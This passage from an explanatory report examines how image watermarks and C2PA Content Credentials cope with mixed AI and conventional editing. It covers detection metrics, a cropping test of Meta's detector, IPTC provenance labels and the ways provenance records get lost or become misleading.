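d′ measures how well a detector's scores separate watermarked from unwatermarked images. If the two groups' average scores are 10 and 2 and both variances are 4, d′ is 8/2 = 4. For the PRC watermark, d′ fell from 9.62 before editing to 3.09 after five edits, and for HSQR it fell from 20.67 to 7.82. The detection rate can therefore stay at 1.00 while the separation shrinks. Five edits with one editor are too few to show whether these watermarks would eventually fail.

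The benchmark's closest test of mixed editing applies seven ordinary changes, such as JPEG compression, blur and brightness changes, separately after each AI edit. Changing the brightness cut PRC's detection rate to 0.83 before any AI editing and to 0.52 after five AI edits. HSQR, TAG-WM, T2SMark and Gaussian Shading still had average detection rates of at least 0.99 over the seven changes. The benchmark does not include splices or copy-moves.

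A watermark that survives a whole chain of edits doesn't show how many edits were made or what they changed. The detector returns the same positive result for the first picture and for the fifth edit, even though the object, style and background are all different by then.

### Cropped pictures and small patches

Pasting an AI patch into a photograph raises a further problem, because only part of the final picture carries the watermark. A Reuters test of cropped images gives a rough idea of the difficulty. Vyas and Davis (2026), in *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own*, made 40 pictures with Meta's Muse Image generator, which adds an invisible watermark called Content Seal. Meta's detection tool verified all 40 originals, but after the reporters cropped them to between about a third and a half of their size, it failed to verify 22 (55%).

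Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping may destroy the signal, although the company said on its website that the tool could identify cropped images. Forty pictures from one generator are a small sample, and the result does not directly apply to other watermarks.

The patch where the road sign stood would be a harder case. It might cover 5% or less of the street photograph, and unmarked pixels would surround it. An examiner could crop the picture to the patch before running the check, but would first have to know where to crop.

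If the check succeeds after round 2, it shows that an AI tool produced or processed some of the pixels, but not which ones, unless the detector works region by region. It gives no evidence about the man, because ordinary splicing adds no AI watermark. It also does not show that AI generated the whole scene, as the Khanna photograph demonstrated.

After round 3, the watermark could cover the whole picture. If Nano Banana, which adds a SynthID watermark, had turned the car red, the check would correctly show that AI had processed the picture but would not detect the splice from round 1.

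### Content Credentials: a signed list of edits

Content Credentials record the edits made to an image. They follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which grew out of projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to support them in October 2023, and Adobe builds them into its Creative Cloud software.

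C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to Identify Synthetic and Non-Synthetic Content* (2026) explains what the record, called a manifest, can contain. The first action in a manifest shows whether the software created the picture or opened an existing one, and later actions list the changes. An action can include the time, the program, a label for the source of the new content, and the outline of the changed region. The manifest can also name the AI model and include the prompt. The software signs all this and adds a hash, a short code that it calculates from the file and that changes if the file does.

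If every tool had kept such a record for the street photograph, it could look like this:

| Round | Action | Label | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Placed, with the man's photograph as a component | Composite of captured elements | Outline of the man |
| 2 | Edited | Edited using Generative AI | Patch where the sign stood |
| 3 | Edited | Edited using Generative AI | The car, or none |

This would answer all four questions from the first section, including the order of the edits, which detectors struggle to recover from pixels. But several entries are optional. C2PA lets tools leave out a region if they cannot define it precisely. Its implementation guidance recommends but does not require listing actions in the order they happened, so it advises software to rely on other evidence of the order, such as the recorded times.

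The labels come from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets metadata standards for the news industry. IPTC (2024) has several that could apply to a mixed picture:

- "Composite of captured elements" means that every part is a capture of real life, as in an ordinary splice of two photographs.
- "Composite including generative AI elements" means that at least one part is generative AI.
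- "Edited using Generative AI" covers changes such as inpainting.
- "Composite of elements" leaves open whether any part is AI-generated.

IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting outpainting* explains that IPTC added the inpainting label because the existing label for synthetic composites was not specific enough. With both labels, a photograph counts as a composite including AI elements if someone pastes in an AI-generated dog by hand, and as an AI edit if an inpainting tool draws the dog into it.

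C2PA does not always use its labels consistently. It defines "Created using Generative AI" as covering pictures that a model made without existing media as the main input. Yet one of its examples puts that label on an AI enhancement of an existing picture, which better fits the definition of "Edited using Generative AI". Software that reads only the labels could mistake a retouched photograph for a wholly generated one.

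### When a tool drops the record

Editing an image in a tool that does not support Content Credentials can invalidate or remove them. If the tool changes the file but keeps the old manifest, the manifest's hash no longer matches the file, and C2PA's specification requires software to reject the manifest. If the tool deletes the manifest, no credentials remain to check. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads also remove the credentials.

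A gap can also make a valid record misleading. Suppose the forger splices in the man with an old program that keeps no record, then uses AI to remove the sign in a program that does. The manifest would list the AI patch and leave out the splice. The only warning would be that the picture had no credentials when the second program opened it. C2PA treats that as a note about unknown provenance, not as an error, and most photographs have no credentials either.

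C2PA's guidance describes a way to recover a lost manifest. Before publication, the owner stores a copy in an online repository and hides an identifying watermark in the picture. If a social media site removes the manifest, software can read the watermark and look up the copy. A fingerprint calculated from the picture's appearance can serve as a fallback, but different pictures can have the same fingerprint, so the guidance recommends that a person confirm the match.

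For the street photograph, this could recover the record up to round 2 if the owner stored the record and the watermark survived the editor in round 3. The recovered record would not mention the red car, but a stored thumbnail would show the car in its original blue. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* that watermarks and credentials can also disagree, because software checks them separately.

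### Pictures that nobody marked

These methods give no information about unmarked pictures, which include old photographs, pictures from most existing cameras, and the output of AI tools that add no watermark. A missing mark is therefore no evidence that a picture is genuine, and a forger can choose tools that leave none.

The usual reply is that marking can be useful without being universal. Sarah Barrington, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Vyas and Davis that catching even 90% of cases, a figure she used as an illustration rather than a measurement, would be a great improvement on catching none. The argument is strong for people who share AI pictures without trying to hide their origin, but weaker for hybrid images, because even a perfect AI watermark would miss the conventional edits, which may be the ones that matter.

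Fragile marks suit a narrower use, in which one organisation marks all its own pictures. A news agency could mark every photograph it publishes, and anyone with the right software could then check a suspicious copy, even if no one else marked their pictures. This would mainly help readers and other newsrooms that have only the copy, since the agency can compare it with the original.
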